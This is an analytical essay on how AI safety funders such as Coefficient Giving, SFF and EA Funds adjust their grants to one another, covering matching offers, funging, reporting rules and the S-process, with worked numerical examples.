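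For each donor, let *t* be the value of a dollar to the shared project, on a scale where a dollar to the donor's own second choice is worth 1 and a dollar to the other donor's second choice is worth 0. If *t*(A) is Alder's value and *t*(B) is Birch's, Alder should pay this share of the gap:

(1 + *t*(A) − *t*(B)) / 2

Suppose the laboratory's gap is $4M. Alder values it at 1.5 and Birch at 2, so Alder pays (1 + 1.5 − 2)/2 = 25% of the gap, or $1M, and Birch pays $3M. Compared with each donor spending everything on its second choice, Alder gains 1.5 × 4 − 1 = 5 units and Birch gains 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 units. Birch pays more because it would lose more if the laboratory got nothing.

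If the formula gives a share below 0 or above 1, one donor pays everything. Cotton-Barratt and Leather add this limit because a donor who wants the project that much would rather fund it alone than let it fail. But the same reasoning weakens the whole approach, because both donors here value the laboratory above their second choices, so neither could credibly threaten to give it nothing.

The formula also gives donors a reason to understate how much they value a project. If Birch claims to value the laboratory at 1.5 instead of 2, its bill falls from $3M to $2M. So the giver's dilemma would return, with donors hiding how much they like a project instead of what they plan to give. Cotton-Barratt and Leather describe their work as preliminary. It covers only two donors, who must already agree on the size of the gap.

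### When a match is conditional

A matching offer is a promise to give more if others give. Whether it adds money depends on what the matching donor would do if nobody accepted. Suppose Alder offers to add $2 to a project for each dollar from outside, and Birch gives $1 that it would otherwise have spent on a different cause. Alder's $2 is extra money for the project only if Alder would not have given it without Birch's dollar.

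| Where Alder's $2 would go without Birch's gift | Added to the project | Added to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| The same project | $1 | $1 |
| Other AI safety grants | $3 | $1 |
| Outside AI safety | $3 | $3 |

In the first case the match makes no difference, because the project would have received Alder's money anyway. In the second case it moves money within the field, so its value depends on how the project compares with Alder's other grants. If *v* and *u* are again the values of the project and of the alternative, here per dollar, and Alder adds *m* dollars for each outside dollar, then Birch's dollar is worth

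*v* + *m*(*v* − *u*)

If Alder's alternative is 90% as good as the project, a 2:1 match makes Birch's dollar worth 1.2*v*, less than the 3*v* that the offer might suggest. If the alternative is half as good, Birch's dollar is worth 2*v*. If the alternative is 50% better than the project, the formula gives zero, because the loss from drawing $2 away from better work cancels the value of Birch's own dollar.

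Most matches also have a maximum. If other donors would claim all of Alder's money before the deadline anyway, a dollar from Birch only claims some of it sooner and adds just $1 to the project.

A match can also add money by persuading people to give more of their own. Karlan and List (2007) tested this in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* by sending fundraising letters to about 50,000 previous donors to an American political nonprofit. Offering a match increased donations per letter by 19%, not counting the matching money. Offering $2 or $3 for each dollar donated worked no better than offering $1.

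Huck and Rasul (2011), in *Matched fundraising*, made a comparison that is more useful for judging additionality. In their experiment with the Bavarian State Opera, 14,000 operagoers received letters about a charitable project. Some letters offered to match gifts with a large donor's money, and others only announced that the donor had already given. People gave less of their own money when offered matching than when they were only told about the large gift. Huck and Rasul conclude that a charity free to use a large gift as it likes should just announce it.

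The two results are compatible because Karlan and List compared a match with no offer at all. If Alder would support a project anyway, the opera experiment suggests that it may attract more money by paying up front. However, both experiments used letters to ordinary donors. A wealthy AI safety donor with advisers may respond differently, and is more likely to ask what happens to unclaimed matching money.

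### Matching offers in AI safety

In August 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replaced its fixed grants to two funds with a match. It offered $2 for every $1 that others gave to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) or the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that use or promote the ideas of effective altruism. According to EA Funds, which runs both, the offer lasted six months and Open Philanthropy would pay up to $3.5M per fund. The match excluded donors who gave the two funds more than $5M a year or seemed to give the wider field more than $20M.

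The old arrangement resembled funging. According to Linch (2023), an appeal from one of the LTFF's managers, an extra $1 from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give $1 less. This mattered because Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022 and 84% of the Infrastructure Fund's. The match was meant to make the funds more independent by giving outside donors a stronger reason to support them.

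Claire Zabel, the Open Philanthropy officer who described the match, wrote that the money would otherwise probably go to the organisation's other longtermist grants, which are meant to benefit the long-term future. The offer therefore fits the second row of the table, at least roughly. Outside donors could direct Open Philanthropy's money towards the two funds, but apart from making their own gifts, they could do little to increase the total available for this kind of work.

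By 21 December 2023, donors had given the $1.75M needed to claim the LTFF's full $3.5M in matching funds. EA Funds had forecast only $720,000 in donations over the whole six months. The Infrastructure Fund had claimed $1.3M, so it had received about $650,000 in donations against a forecast of $402,000. These totals don't show how much the match itself added, because EA Funds was also appealing publicly for money to cover urgent shortages, and some donors may have moved gifts from other AI safety groups.

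The LTFF's donors probably had less influence over Open Philanthropy's money than they thought. The LTFF reached its matching limit more than a month before the deadline and kept asking for donations. If one person hadn't given $1,000 in September, later donations would probably have brought in the same $2,000 of matching money. At the Infrastructure Fund, most of the match was still available, so each extra dollar could bring in another $2.

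Open Philanthropy seems to have kept to the condition. It later recommended two grants to EA Funds worth $5.03M, partly for operating costs. If these grants paid for the match, as the amounts suggest, Open Philanthropy held back much of the $7M maximum. In the table's sense, the match affected which projects got the money.

Coefficient Giving has also made formal 1:1 matching offers to a few grantees to encourage them to find more donors, though it gave no names or amounts when it mentioned these offers. Such an offer isn't really conditional if Coefficient would fill the gap itself when the grantee failed to raise the money, so donors should ask whether it would.

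Some grantees limit the share of their income that can come from Good Ventures, which creates an "implicit" match. These matches are harder to fake because the grantee sets the limit. If the limit is a fraction *c* of the grantee's income, each outside dollar lets Good Ventures give another *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars. That is $1 for a limit of one half, 67 cents for 40%, and 50 cents for one third. Coefficient's figure of about $1 therefore applies only to groups whose limit is close to half.

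For an outside gift to bring in more money from Good Ventures, the limit also has to be what restricts Good Ventures' grant. Suppose a policy group can get at most half its funding from Good Ventures and raises $2M from others, while Good Ventures is willing to give $3M. Good Ventures can give only $2M, so another $1M from outside lets it give $1M more. After that, further outside gifts bring in nothing from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures had wanted to give only $1.5M, even the first extra dollar would have brought in nothing. Conversely, if an outside donor withdraws $1M from a group at its limit, the group may have to give up $1M from Good Ventures as well.

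The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges in its 2025 round. SFF (2025) recommended $34.33M, of which $9.71M, or 28%, depended on donations from others. Match rates varied, with examples including $0.50, $1 and $3 per outside dollar. About 15 organisations would receive more than half of their recommended money through matching pledges. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, $1.39M of the recommended $1.61M was a matching pledge.

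Applicants could receive part of their grant as a pledge, and SFF's algorithm gave those who did a higher evaluation to account for the outside money they would have to raise. This is reasonable if the pledge attracts new donations, but an organisation with loyal supporters might claim the whole pledge with money it would have raised anyway. Its evaluation would then include credit for donations that the pledge didn't cause, and it could win a larger grant, leaving less for a group without such supporters. SFF could reduce this problem by matching only donations above what an organisation usually raises, much as Shulman suggested paying only for new needs.

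In 2026 SFF announced a prize of $5M to $20M for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The inspections would look for security risks before the companies release new models. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5M, plus another $5M "at a 1:2 matching rate with other funders". This presumably means $1 from Tallinn for every $2 from others. Other funders would have to give $10M to claim all of his second $5M, which would bring the prize to $20M.

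On that reading, the first $5M doesn't depend on other funders. Each outside dollar would add $1.50 to the prize until others had given $10M. By contrast, Tallinn's conditional $10M for Lightcone Commons depended on others reaching a fixed total.

Half of the $20M would therefore have to come from funders other than Tallinn. If he would otherwise give his matching money to other AI safety work, an outside dollar adds $1.50 to the prize but only $1 to the field. The prize pays out only if someone starts a qualifying inspection. Until then, an outside funder who sets money aside for it may be withholding it from projects that could use it now.

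## How AI safety funders adjust to one another's grants

Matching offers come with published terms, but more often an AI safety funder hears that someone else has given to a project it was considering and decides privately what to do about its own grant. Outsiders seldom learn of these decisions. The best-documented case became public in 2024, when a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of taking back money it had promised.

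### The Open Philanthropy and SFF case

The commenter had heard that Open Philanthropy approved a grant to an AI safety project that could still use more money, and that SFF then promised the project a grant too. In this version, Open Philanthropy found out about SFF's promise before paying its own grant and cut that grant by exactly the amount promised.

The commenter corrected the story and apologised after hearing from someone involved, who asked to stay anonymous. In late 2022 or early 2023, while the project was still discussing its application with Open Philanthropy, it received $200,000 in speculation grants from SFF, which are quick grants made outside SFF's main rounds. Open Philanthropy had not yet promised the project any money, so it did not break a promise when it then offered the lower end of the project's proposed budget, minus the $200,000. According to Manifund, about 40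 people now have budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to make speculation grants.

If the lower budget was $600,000, Open Philanthropy would have paid $400,000, and the project would have had $600,000 with or without SFF. The table compares this response with two others Open Philanthropy could have chosen. It assumes that SFF's money would not otherwise have gone to AI safety.

| Open Philanthropy's response | Added to the project | Freed for Open Philanthropy | Added to AI safety if the freed money stays in the field | Added to AI safety if it leaves |
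|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full funging | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Half funging | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| No funging | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

If SFF would have given the $200,000 to another AI safety project instead, every figure in the last two columns falls by $200,000.

As long as Open Philanthropy spent the freed money on AI safety, its response did not change the field's total funding. But it did affect who chose the next project, which was the anonymous grantee's complaint. Open Philanthropy could spend another $200,000 on work it liked, while SFF could not spend more on its own priorities. If SFF thought Open Philanthropy's next grant was 70% as good as this project, full funging removed 30% of the value SFF had hoped to add, and half funging would have removed 15%.

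The grantee also regretted not making clear that part of SFF's money was unrestricted. For example, if SFF had meant $80,000 of the $200,000 for other work, Open Philanthropy subtracted $80,000 that did not overlap with its own grant. The grantee could still run the programme at the lower budget, but only by giving up the other work. Open Philanthropy might have made the same offer even if it had known this.

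An Open Philanthropy employee replied that they couldn't identify the project. They agreed that once a funder has agreed to fund something, it generally shouldn't cut its grant by the full amount other grantmakers give. But Open Philanthropy made this reduction before it had agreed to a grant, so this principle doesn't settle whether the reduction was acceptable.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended a similar reduction to his own grant as very reasonable. Open Philanthropy had approved a grant for him, another funder gave him a smaller one, and Open Philanthropy paid only the difference. The money was for his salary over a fixed period of research, and he would not have worked longer if he had received both grants in full.

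Nanda also pointed out that a funder may think a project is worth giving $100,000 but would do harm with $200,000, for example by growing too fast. A second $100,000 grant would then make the first a mistake. This could also explain the reduction in the anonymous case. However, the people running that project had a larger budget in mind, so they presumably believed they could use more money, whereas Nanda had no use for more. Open Philanthropy may have disagreed with them about the value of the larger budget.

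Nanda also saw drawbacks to full funging. It gives applicants a reason to hide their other funding and discourages other funders from supporting anything Open Philanthropy might pay for. He thought partial funging was probably better.

### Habryka's half-and-half rule

Oliver Habryka, who has recommended grants for both SFF and Lightspeed Grants, described such a compromise in the same discussion. If he wants an organisation to have *A* dollars and another funder wants it to have *B*, each pays half of its own figure:

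total = *A*/2 + *B*/2

Suppose Alder thinks a project should have $300,000 and Birch thinks it should have $500,000. Each pays half of its own target, $150,000 from Alder and $250,000 from Birch, so the project gets $400,000. The total is halfway between the two targets, as in GiveWell's compromise with a donor in 2014.

Without a rule, how much each funder gives depends on who goes first. If Alder goes first and pays $300,000, Birch adds $200,000. If Birch goes first and pays $500,000, Alder adds nothing. Each gains by waiting, so this is the giver's dilemma again.

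Habryka also thought that if he had already funded an organisation to the level he thought right, and another funder then raised it to the higher level they preferred, he could fairly withdraw half of the excess. In the example, Alder has paid $300,000 and Birch brings the total to $500,000, so Alder takes back $100,000. The project again has $400,000, but each funder has now paid $200,000. Alder pays $50,000 more than if the two had agreed in advance, so it still has some reason to wait.

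The rule also relies on both funders being honest about the level they want. The table shows what happens if they aren't.

| Claims | Alder pays | Birch pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest ($300,000 and $500,000) | $150,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Alder claims $100,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| Birch claims $700,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 |
| Alder claims $0, Birch claims $1M | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

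Alder gets exactly the total it wants and saves $100,000 by understating its figure. Birch can also get the total it wants by overstating its figure, but it has to pay for the increase itself. If each keeps adjusting its claim to the other's, they end up in the last row, where Birch pays for everything. Funders who deal with each other every year have a reason not to misstate their figures, because each would eventually notice if the other's claims didn't match its behaviour.

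Habryka stated the rule for funders that give away similar amounts each year, but Coefficient and SFF give away very different amounts. On Manifund's figures for 2026, SFF has about 6% of their combined money, but it would pay 37.5% of the total if it were in Alder's position. If they instead weighted their shares by budget, Coefficient would pay 94% of its $500,000 figure, or $470,000, and SFF would pay 6% of its $300,000 figure, or $18,000. The project would get $488,000, so SFF's doubts about the larger budget would hardly reduce the grant.

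### What grantees must report

Funders can adjust to each other's grants only if they know about them, and they often rely on grantees to tell them. Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, which also cover independent study and career changes, require students to report any other award above $1,000 for the same expenses. People on research scholarships who accept another funder's money for the same purpose must, by default, return Open Philanthropy's money for the period when the two grants overlap.

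Suppose a researcher has $30,000 from Open Philanthropy for six months, and a second funder offers $10,000 for the last two. The researcher returns $10,000 to Open Philanthropy and is no better off, so this is full funging. If the second funder offers only $4,000 for those two months, a literal reading of the rule still requires the researcher to return $10,000, which would leave them $6,000 worse off than if they had declined the second grant. Open Philanthropy would probably not insist on this, since it allows case-by-case exceptions.

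An exception lets the researcher keep both grants if the second funder confirms directly that it intends its money as a supplement. A short message can therefore reduce the displacement rate from 100 cents per dollar to zero, but the second funder has to know about the rule. In the 2022–23 case, by the grantee's account, Open Philanthropy subtracted SFF's money without talking to SFF.

Coefficient Giving also considers applicants' other funding before making a grant. *Career development and transition funding* says the funder may turn down promising applicants who have found equivalent support elsewhere. It is more flexible if that support comes with heavy restrictions, such as teaching duties or limits on research topics. This policy directs Coefficient's money to people who would otherwise lack support, but it also gives applicants a reason to delay applying elsewhere until Coefficient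 has decided.

Coefficient Giving has no similar published rule for organisations. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, an organisation with a restricted grant must return what it hasn't used by the end of the project or ask for an extension. If another funder pays for part of the same project, the organisation could be left with Coefficient money it has to return. General support grants don't have this requirement. Most adjustments for organisations therefore probably happen while a grant is still under discussion, as in the anonymous case, and outsiders can't observe them.

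### Separation, exit and handover

Funders can also change who is responsible for a whole category of grants. Until 2023, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds shared several people. Asya Bergal and Max Daniel, who chaired the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, both worked at Open Philanthropy under Claire Zabel. Zabel also sat on the board of EA Funds' parent organisation and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds.

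Parikh announced in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that both chairs would step down and another board member would take over Zabel's role. He hoped people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that EA Funds could support work Open Philanthropy found less promising. The 2:1 match was part of the same plan. The separation was partial, because Open Philanthropy's staff could still serve as ordinary fund managers.

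The separation probably reduced displacement between the two funders. Two funders with the same judgement want to pay for the same projects, so a grant from one often frees the other's money. If they disagree more, it is less likely that each would have funded what the other chooses.

But sharing staff had also given funders useful information. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal wrote that reading the fund's applications had shown her what projects people wanted to do, which helped her understand what her team at Open Philanthropy might fund. Funders can get some of this information through formal arrangements instead. The LTFF and one Open Philanthropy team had already been sharing information about applicants fairly systematically for about a year.

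An exit grant is a final, often large, grant that gives a grantee time to find other supporters. Open Philanthropy made one when it spun off its work on criminal justice reform. There is less evidence of exit grants in AI safety. One forum commenter suggested that the match for EA Funds was also an exit grant, and Zabel's explanation partly supports this. She wrote that the match would give the funds time to build relationships with other donors, and she made no commitment beyond six months. After donations and matching money had come in, Linch judged that neither fund was very short of money for roughly the next six months.

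According to Manifund, the LTFF gave about $5M to $6M a year through 2024 but only $1.2M in 2025, before it closed in 2026. One would expect such a drop if Open Philanthropy withdrew and nobody took its place. However, the fund's managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over certain types of grants, so a shortage of donors may not have been the main cause.

Because an exit grant may bring several years of giving forward, it can also make a coalition's total look more generous than it is.

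Coefficient's handover of its career programme to BlueDot is better documented. In May 2026 the two organisations began evaluating applications together, but Coefficient still made the final decisions. On 4 September BlueDot took over the programme, supported by a grant from Coefficient. If BlueDot awards $5M that Coefficient would otherwise have awarded, BlueDot's grantmaking total rises by $5M, but the field receives no additional money.

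The handover may still have improved the service. Coefficient aimed to review applications within six weeks, while BlueDot reports an average of 12 days for its career transition grants. The handover also frees Coefficient's grantmakers for other work, which matters if staff time limits its giving. But applicants rejected by one of the two organisations could previously try the other, and now they have one fewer place to apply.

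### Leaving grants to donors who suit them better

A funder can also leave a project to someone else from the start. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Across all causes, it directed over $200M in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its annual letter. An adviser who knows several donors' plans can divide projects among them so two donors don't accidentally pay for the same thing.

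Coefficient says it can typically offer these donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient made this estimate itself while trying to recruit donors, but part of the difference could plausibly come from Good Ventures choosing not to fund some projects that Coefficient's staff think are excellent. If Good Ventures has ruled out a project, an outside donor who pays for it isn't replacing money Good Ventures would have given to it. A donor can check this by asking Coefficient whether it would recommend the project to Good Ventures if the donor declined.

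This division of labour has made Coefficient's refusals harder to interpret. A commenter under *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a forum thread by Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that Good Ventures once accepted almost every grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. So if Open Philanthropy didn't recommend a grant, outsiders could roughly assume that most of its staff didn't think it was better than the grants they did recommend. Now the staff may like a project that Good Ventures won't pay for, so other funders can't take the lack of a grant to mean that the staff disliked the project.

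Other funders share advisers less formally. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, as Manifund notes. He could tell each funder what the other already supports, but nobody has published how much of this he shares.

### Why policy money is harder to replace

Donors' identities matter most in policy work, because a policy group needs the trust of legislators and officials, and opponents can use its list of donors to question its motives. They matter less to a laboratory, which can buy the same computing time with anyone's money and whose results other researchers can check whoever paid for them. Coefficient gives the example of some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not be a good fit for Good Ventures.

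This changes what a gift is worth when it displaces another funder. The earlier formula, (1 − *p*)*v* + *pu*, assumed that a project is worth the same whoever pays for it. If it is worth *v* with the new donor's money but *w* with the other funder's, the expected value of the gift becomes

*v* − *pw* + *pu*

Suppose a conservative think tank would produce 10 units of value with $1M from a conservative donor, but only 6 with $1M from Good Ventures, because some legislators would dismiss its work. If Good Ventures would certainly have made the grant otherwise, and its next-best grant is worth 5 units, the conservative donor's gift is worth 10 − 6 + 5 = 9 units. If both donors' money were equally useful to the think tank, the gift would be worth only 10 − 10 + 5 = 5 units. Full displacement therefore reduces a gift's value less in policy work, because replacing one donor with a better-suited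 one is itself a benefit.

If a donor has a commercial interest in a law, however, its gift might make the group less credible than Good Ventures' money would, and *w* would then be higher than *v*.

Some funders restrict whose money they accept or which investments they hold to avoid this problem. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. According to Manifund, Coefficient donates its stakes in AI companies to keep its policy funding independent of any financial interest in them.

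Tax rules can make two equal grants from the same funder worth different amounts to a grantee. An American public charity must show that enough of its support comes from the public. Coefficient tells grantees that grants from its donor-advised funds at two outside institutions count as public support, while grants from the Good Ventures Foundation or the Coefficient Giving Action Fund don't. A charity close to failing the test may therefore need its grant to come from a donor-advised fund. This applies to American research charities as well as policy groups.

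Research money isn't perfectly interchangeable either. A group that tests an AI company's models may lose credibility if that company pays for the tests. But most research groups can accept money from a wider range of donors than policy groups can, so displacement in research is closer to the simple case in which only the amount matters.

### Sharing information and judging alone

Funders who don't tell each other about planned grants may pay for the same thing twice. If two funders each give a laboratory $1M for tests that cost $1M, the second million may sit unused for a year. Coefficient makes this harder to avoid by asking grantees not to talk publicly about a grant until it has paid them, although they can tell trusted colleagues and advisers. More than 99% of the grants Coefficient recommends eventually go through, so another funder could easily be unaware of a grant that is almost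 certain.

Sharing information also helps a funder judge whether a project is sound. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, written from the LTFF's point of view, explains that new grantmakers often can't tell whether other funders never looked at an unfunded project or rejected it for good reasons, bad reasons, or reasons the new grantmaker doesn't share. Some unfunded projects are bargains and others would do harm, and a new grantmaker may not know which is which.

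Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any one of several well-meaning people can start a project alone, and each relies on their own judgement, the project will go ahead more often than it should. The most optimistic person decides, and that person may be optimistic because of a mistake.

Suppose each funder has a 60% chance of approving a good project and a 10% chance of approving a harmful one. The table compares a single funder with five who judge independently.

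| Who decides | Good project gets funded | Harmful project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 60% | 10% |
| Five funders, any of whom can fund it alone | 99% | 41% |
| Five funders, and most must approve | 68% | 1% |

When five funders each decide alone, almost every good project gets funded, but a harmful one is about four times as likely to be funded as it would be with a single funder. If a majority of the five must approve, they are more likely than a single funder to fund a good project and less likely to fund a harmful one, but they still turn down about a third of the good projects.

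Which arrangement is best depends on how common and how serious harmful projects are. If nine in ten proposals are good, letting each of the five funders act alone is better than a majority vote unless a harmful project does about seven times as much damage as a good one does good. Most research grants probably don't carry such a risk, but some projects might, such as a political campaign that turns legislators against AI regulation or research that accidentally makes AI systems more dangerous.

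Bostrom and colleagues argue for a "principle of conformity", under which people would sometimes defer to the group instead of acting on their own view. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical response, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support this principle. Useful ideas have often needed someone to act when most people disagreed. A new funder who defers to every earlier rejection adds little besides money.

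The benefits in the table shrink if the funders' judgements aren't independent. If all five read the same forum and rely on the same adviser, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so they learn less from a majority vote. Ville and Jona surveyed the funding landscape in 2023 and counted five new grantmaking bodies launched that year. How much these added to the range of judgement depends partly on how closely they followed the existing funders.

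Funders can share the amounts they plan to give without sharing their opinions of the projects. That would prevent most double funding and still let each funder judge projects for itself. Sharing opinions is riskier, because a funder who sees that another has rejected a project may stop investigating it. Funders keep more of the benefit of independent judgement if they form provisional views before comparing them.

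Opinions are also harder to share for practical reasons. A funder who doubts an applicant's honesty or competence may be unwilling to write this down where a dozen other people can read it. Data protection rules limit what funders can share about individuals. Sharing takes staff time, so it makes more sense for large grants than for small ones. One participant in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* therefore proposed that funders ask a trusted third party who knows about earlier rejections, instead of building a database that everyone can search. This would expose less information but depend heavily on the third party's accuracy and discretion.

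In 2026 SFF tried a more limited form of consultation. Its Advisory Organizations Panel, which Manifund describes, consists of nine outside groups, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI. SFF's operating company asked them to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefits and harms was disputed. The panel can't approve or veto grants, though earlier communications had wrongly suggested that it could. A funder can still back a project that most of the panel dislikes, but it will know about the objections.

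Coefficient Giving now makes grant decisions faster. In September 2026 it wrote that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10M for an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. This speed helps grantees who can't wait, but it leaves other funders little time to tell Coefficient that they were about to fund the project or had already turned it down.

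## Joint grant rounds that allocate several donors' money by formula

Funders who choose grants in the same round don't have to find out one another's plans grant by grant. SFF runs such rounds using the S-process, and Lightcone Commons opened a similar round to other donors in July 2026. In both, evaluators and donors enter their preferences into a program, which calculates which donors fund which grants.

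### How the S-process works

The "S" stands for "simulation". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method with Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded SFF. A round works like this:

1. Evaluators read the applications. For each project they assess, they draw a marginal value function, a curve that states how much good each further dollar would do. It starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero where more money would be useless.
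2. Each funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, to state how much it values letting each of them direct another dollar.
3. The program assigns the funders' money to evaluators and the evaluators' money to projects, always where the remaining value is highest.
4. Everyone looks at the result, discusses it over a series of meetings and revises the curves. A funder can also simulate what would happen if it relied more on a particular evaluator.
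5. The funders make final adjustments and decide whether to pay.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) explains that the process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them agree on. The evaluators don't vote, and the process is closer to letting each of five funders act alone than to requiring a majority, so it should miss few good projects but let through more harmful ones. To partly offset this, SFF includes a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of the other evaluators' curves.

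The funders' curves for evaluators can affect the allocation more than SFF's plans do. SFF divides its evaluators into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, and it expected the Freedom Track to direct $2M to $4M in 2026. According to Manifund, the track directed $31.22M, almost half of the round. People can also overrule the result, as when SFF's operating company did not process some grants that evaluators had recommended that year.

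### A worked example

Suppose two donors, Alder and Birch, each have $4M for three projects: a laboratory, a think tank and a training course. Alder relies on the evaluator Ana, and Birch relies on the evaluator Ben. The table shows how many units of good each evaluator expects from each successive $1M given to a project. The course can use only $2M.

| Project | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
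| Laboratory | 10, 8, 5, 3 | 4, 2, 1, 0 |
| Think tank | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 10, 8, 5, 3 |
| Course | 7, 6, 0, 0 | 7, 6, 0, 0 |

If Alder is the only funder, the program follows Ana's values. It gives $2M to the laboratory (worth 10 and 8 units), $2M to the course (7 and 6), and nothing to the think tank. If Alder let Ben direct $1M of its money, that million would go to the think tank instead of the course.

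Now suppose Birch joins, and Alder again relies only on Ana. Because the budgets are equal, we can treat Ana and Ben as taking turns to place $1M at a time. Ana places her first $2M in the laboratory, and Ben places his in the think tank. Both then prefer the course, so each funds half of it. Ana places her last $1M in the laboratory, and Ben places his in the think tank.

| Project | Alder alone | Alder pays with Birch present | Birch pays | New total | Change |
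|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $2M | $3M | $0 | $3M | +$1M |
| Think tank | $0 | $0 | $3M | $3M | +$3M |
| Course | $2M | $1M | $1M | $2M | $0 |
| **Total** | **$4M** | **$4M** | **$4M** | **$8M** | **+$4M** |

When Birch gives the course $1M, $1M of the other donors' money moves from the course to the laboratory, so the laboratory gains $1M and the course gains nothing. The displacement rate at the course is therefore 100 cents per dollar, even though the round as a whole grows by Birch's full contribution.

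The round grows by the full $4M only because Alder's budget is fixed. The program divides whatever budgets the funders enter, so Alder could enter $3M after hearing that Birch will take part.

Either funder could gain by giving after the other. If Birch waits until Alder has paid $2M each to the laboratory and the course, Birch can put all $4M of its money into the think tank. Compared with the joint round, this moves $1M from the laboratory to the think tank. The change is a loss of 5 units by Ana's values but a gain of 2 by Ben's, because the think tank's fourth million is worth 3 units to Ben and the laboratory's third is worth 1.

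Inside a round, nobody can gain this way, because the program calculates all the grants together. But Birch can get the same result by having Ben enter zero for the course, so that Alder pays for all of it. Alder can do the same to Birch. The table shows the total value of the three projects in each case.

| What the funders do | Value to Alder (Ana's values) | Value to Birch (Ben's values) |
|---|---|---|
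| Both are honest | 43 | 43 |
| Only Birch hides its interest in the course | 38 | 45 |
| Only Alder hides its interest in the course | 45 | 38 |
| Both hide it | 33 | 33 |

If both hide their interest, nobody pays for the course, and both do worse than if they had been honest. The giver's dilemma therefore remains, but it is weaker because Ben would have to defend his zero in meetings with Ana, and the two funders may well share another round next year. Birch could also avoid misleading anyone by staying out of the round and giving after SFF publishes the results.

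### SFF's 2026 Main Round

SFF's 2026 Main Round offers a test of whether one donor gives less when another joins. SFF recommended $63.13M in the round, $34.10M from Tallinn and $29.03M from Dustin Moskovitz. Its call for applications named only Tallinn as the funder, so Moskovitz seems to have joined later.

Tallinn was also the only funder in 2025, when SFF recommended $34.33M. His part fell from that amount by $0.23M, or 0.7%, when Moskovitz added $29.03M. If Tallinn had cut his part by 80 cents for each dollar Moskovitz added, as a single donor does in the standard model's example, it would have fallen to about $11M.

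Excluding matching pledges, Tallinn's part was about $25M in both 2025 and 2026. Matching pledges added $9.71M in 2025 and about $9.0M in 2026.

SFF had rounds with more than one funder before 2026, although Manifund describes that year's round as the first. The second round of 2021 had three funders, and one in 2023 had several. The 2026 round is a clearer test because Tallinn was the sole funder in 2024 and 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) confirms this for 2024.

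Tallinn's 2025 giving may still be too low a baseline, because he might have given more in 2026 if Moskovitz had not taken part. There were more good projects than Tallinn was funding. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, wrote after his third round as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that many strong applicants were "growing beyond our ability to support them". SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn had funded, to interest other donors.

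SFF's own estimates give a rough idea of how much more Tallinn would have given alone. SFF expected the 2026 Main Round to distribute at most $28M. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the main 2024 round distributed $19.86M against an upper estimate of $15M, so Tallinn exceeded the estimate by about a third. He exceeded the 2025 estimate by about 70%. If he had exceeded the 2026 estimate by similar margins, he would have given between $37M and $48M alone, and the displacement rate would be roughly 10 to 50 cents per dollar. But SFF's annual totals were $33M in 2023, $41M in 2024 and $35M in 2025, with no clear upward trend. Displacement inside the round was therefore probably small, though the comparison can't show that it was zero.

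### What happened to individual grantees

Tallinn's total stayed level, but his grants to individual groups changed a lot. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, he and Moskovitz jointly fund 70 of the 115 grants, and Tallinn alone funds the other 45. The table gives some examples of groups that he also funded in 2025. Amounts are in thousands of dollars and include matching pledges.

| Grantee | Tallinn 2025 | Tallinn 2026 | Moskovitz 2026 | Total 2026 |
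|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA (screens orders for synthetic DNA) | 1,500 | 30 | 662 | 692 |
| FAR AI (AI safety research) | 919 | 104 | 771 | 875 |
| James Payor (independent researcher) | 202 | 9 | 198 | 207 |
| Palisade Research (AI risk research) | 1,133 | 482 | 1,360 | 1,842 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure (runs Lightcone Commons) | 1,311 | 671 | 3,011 | 3,682 |
| METR (tests AI models' abilities) | 548 | 2,201 | 0 | 2,201 |

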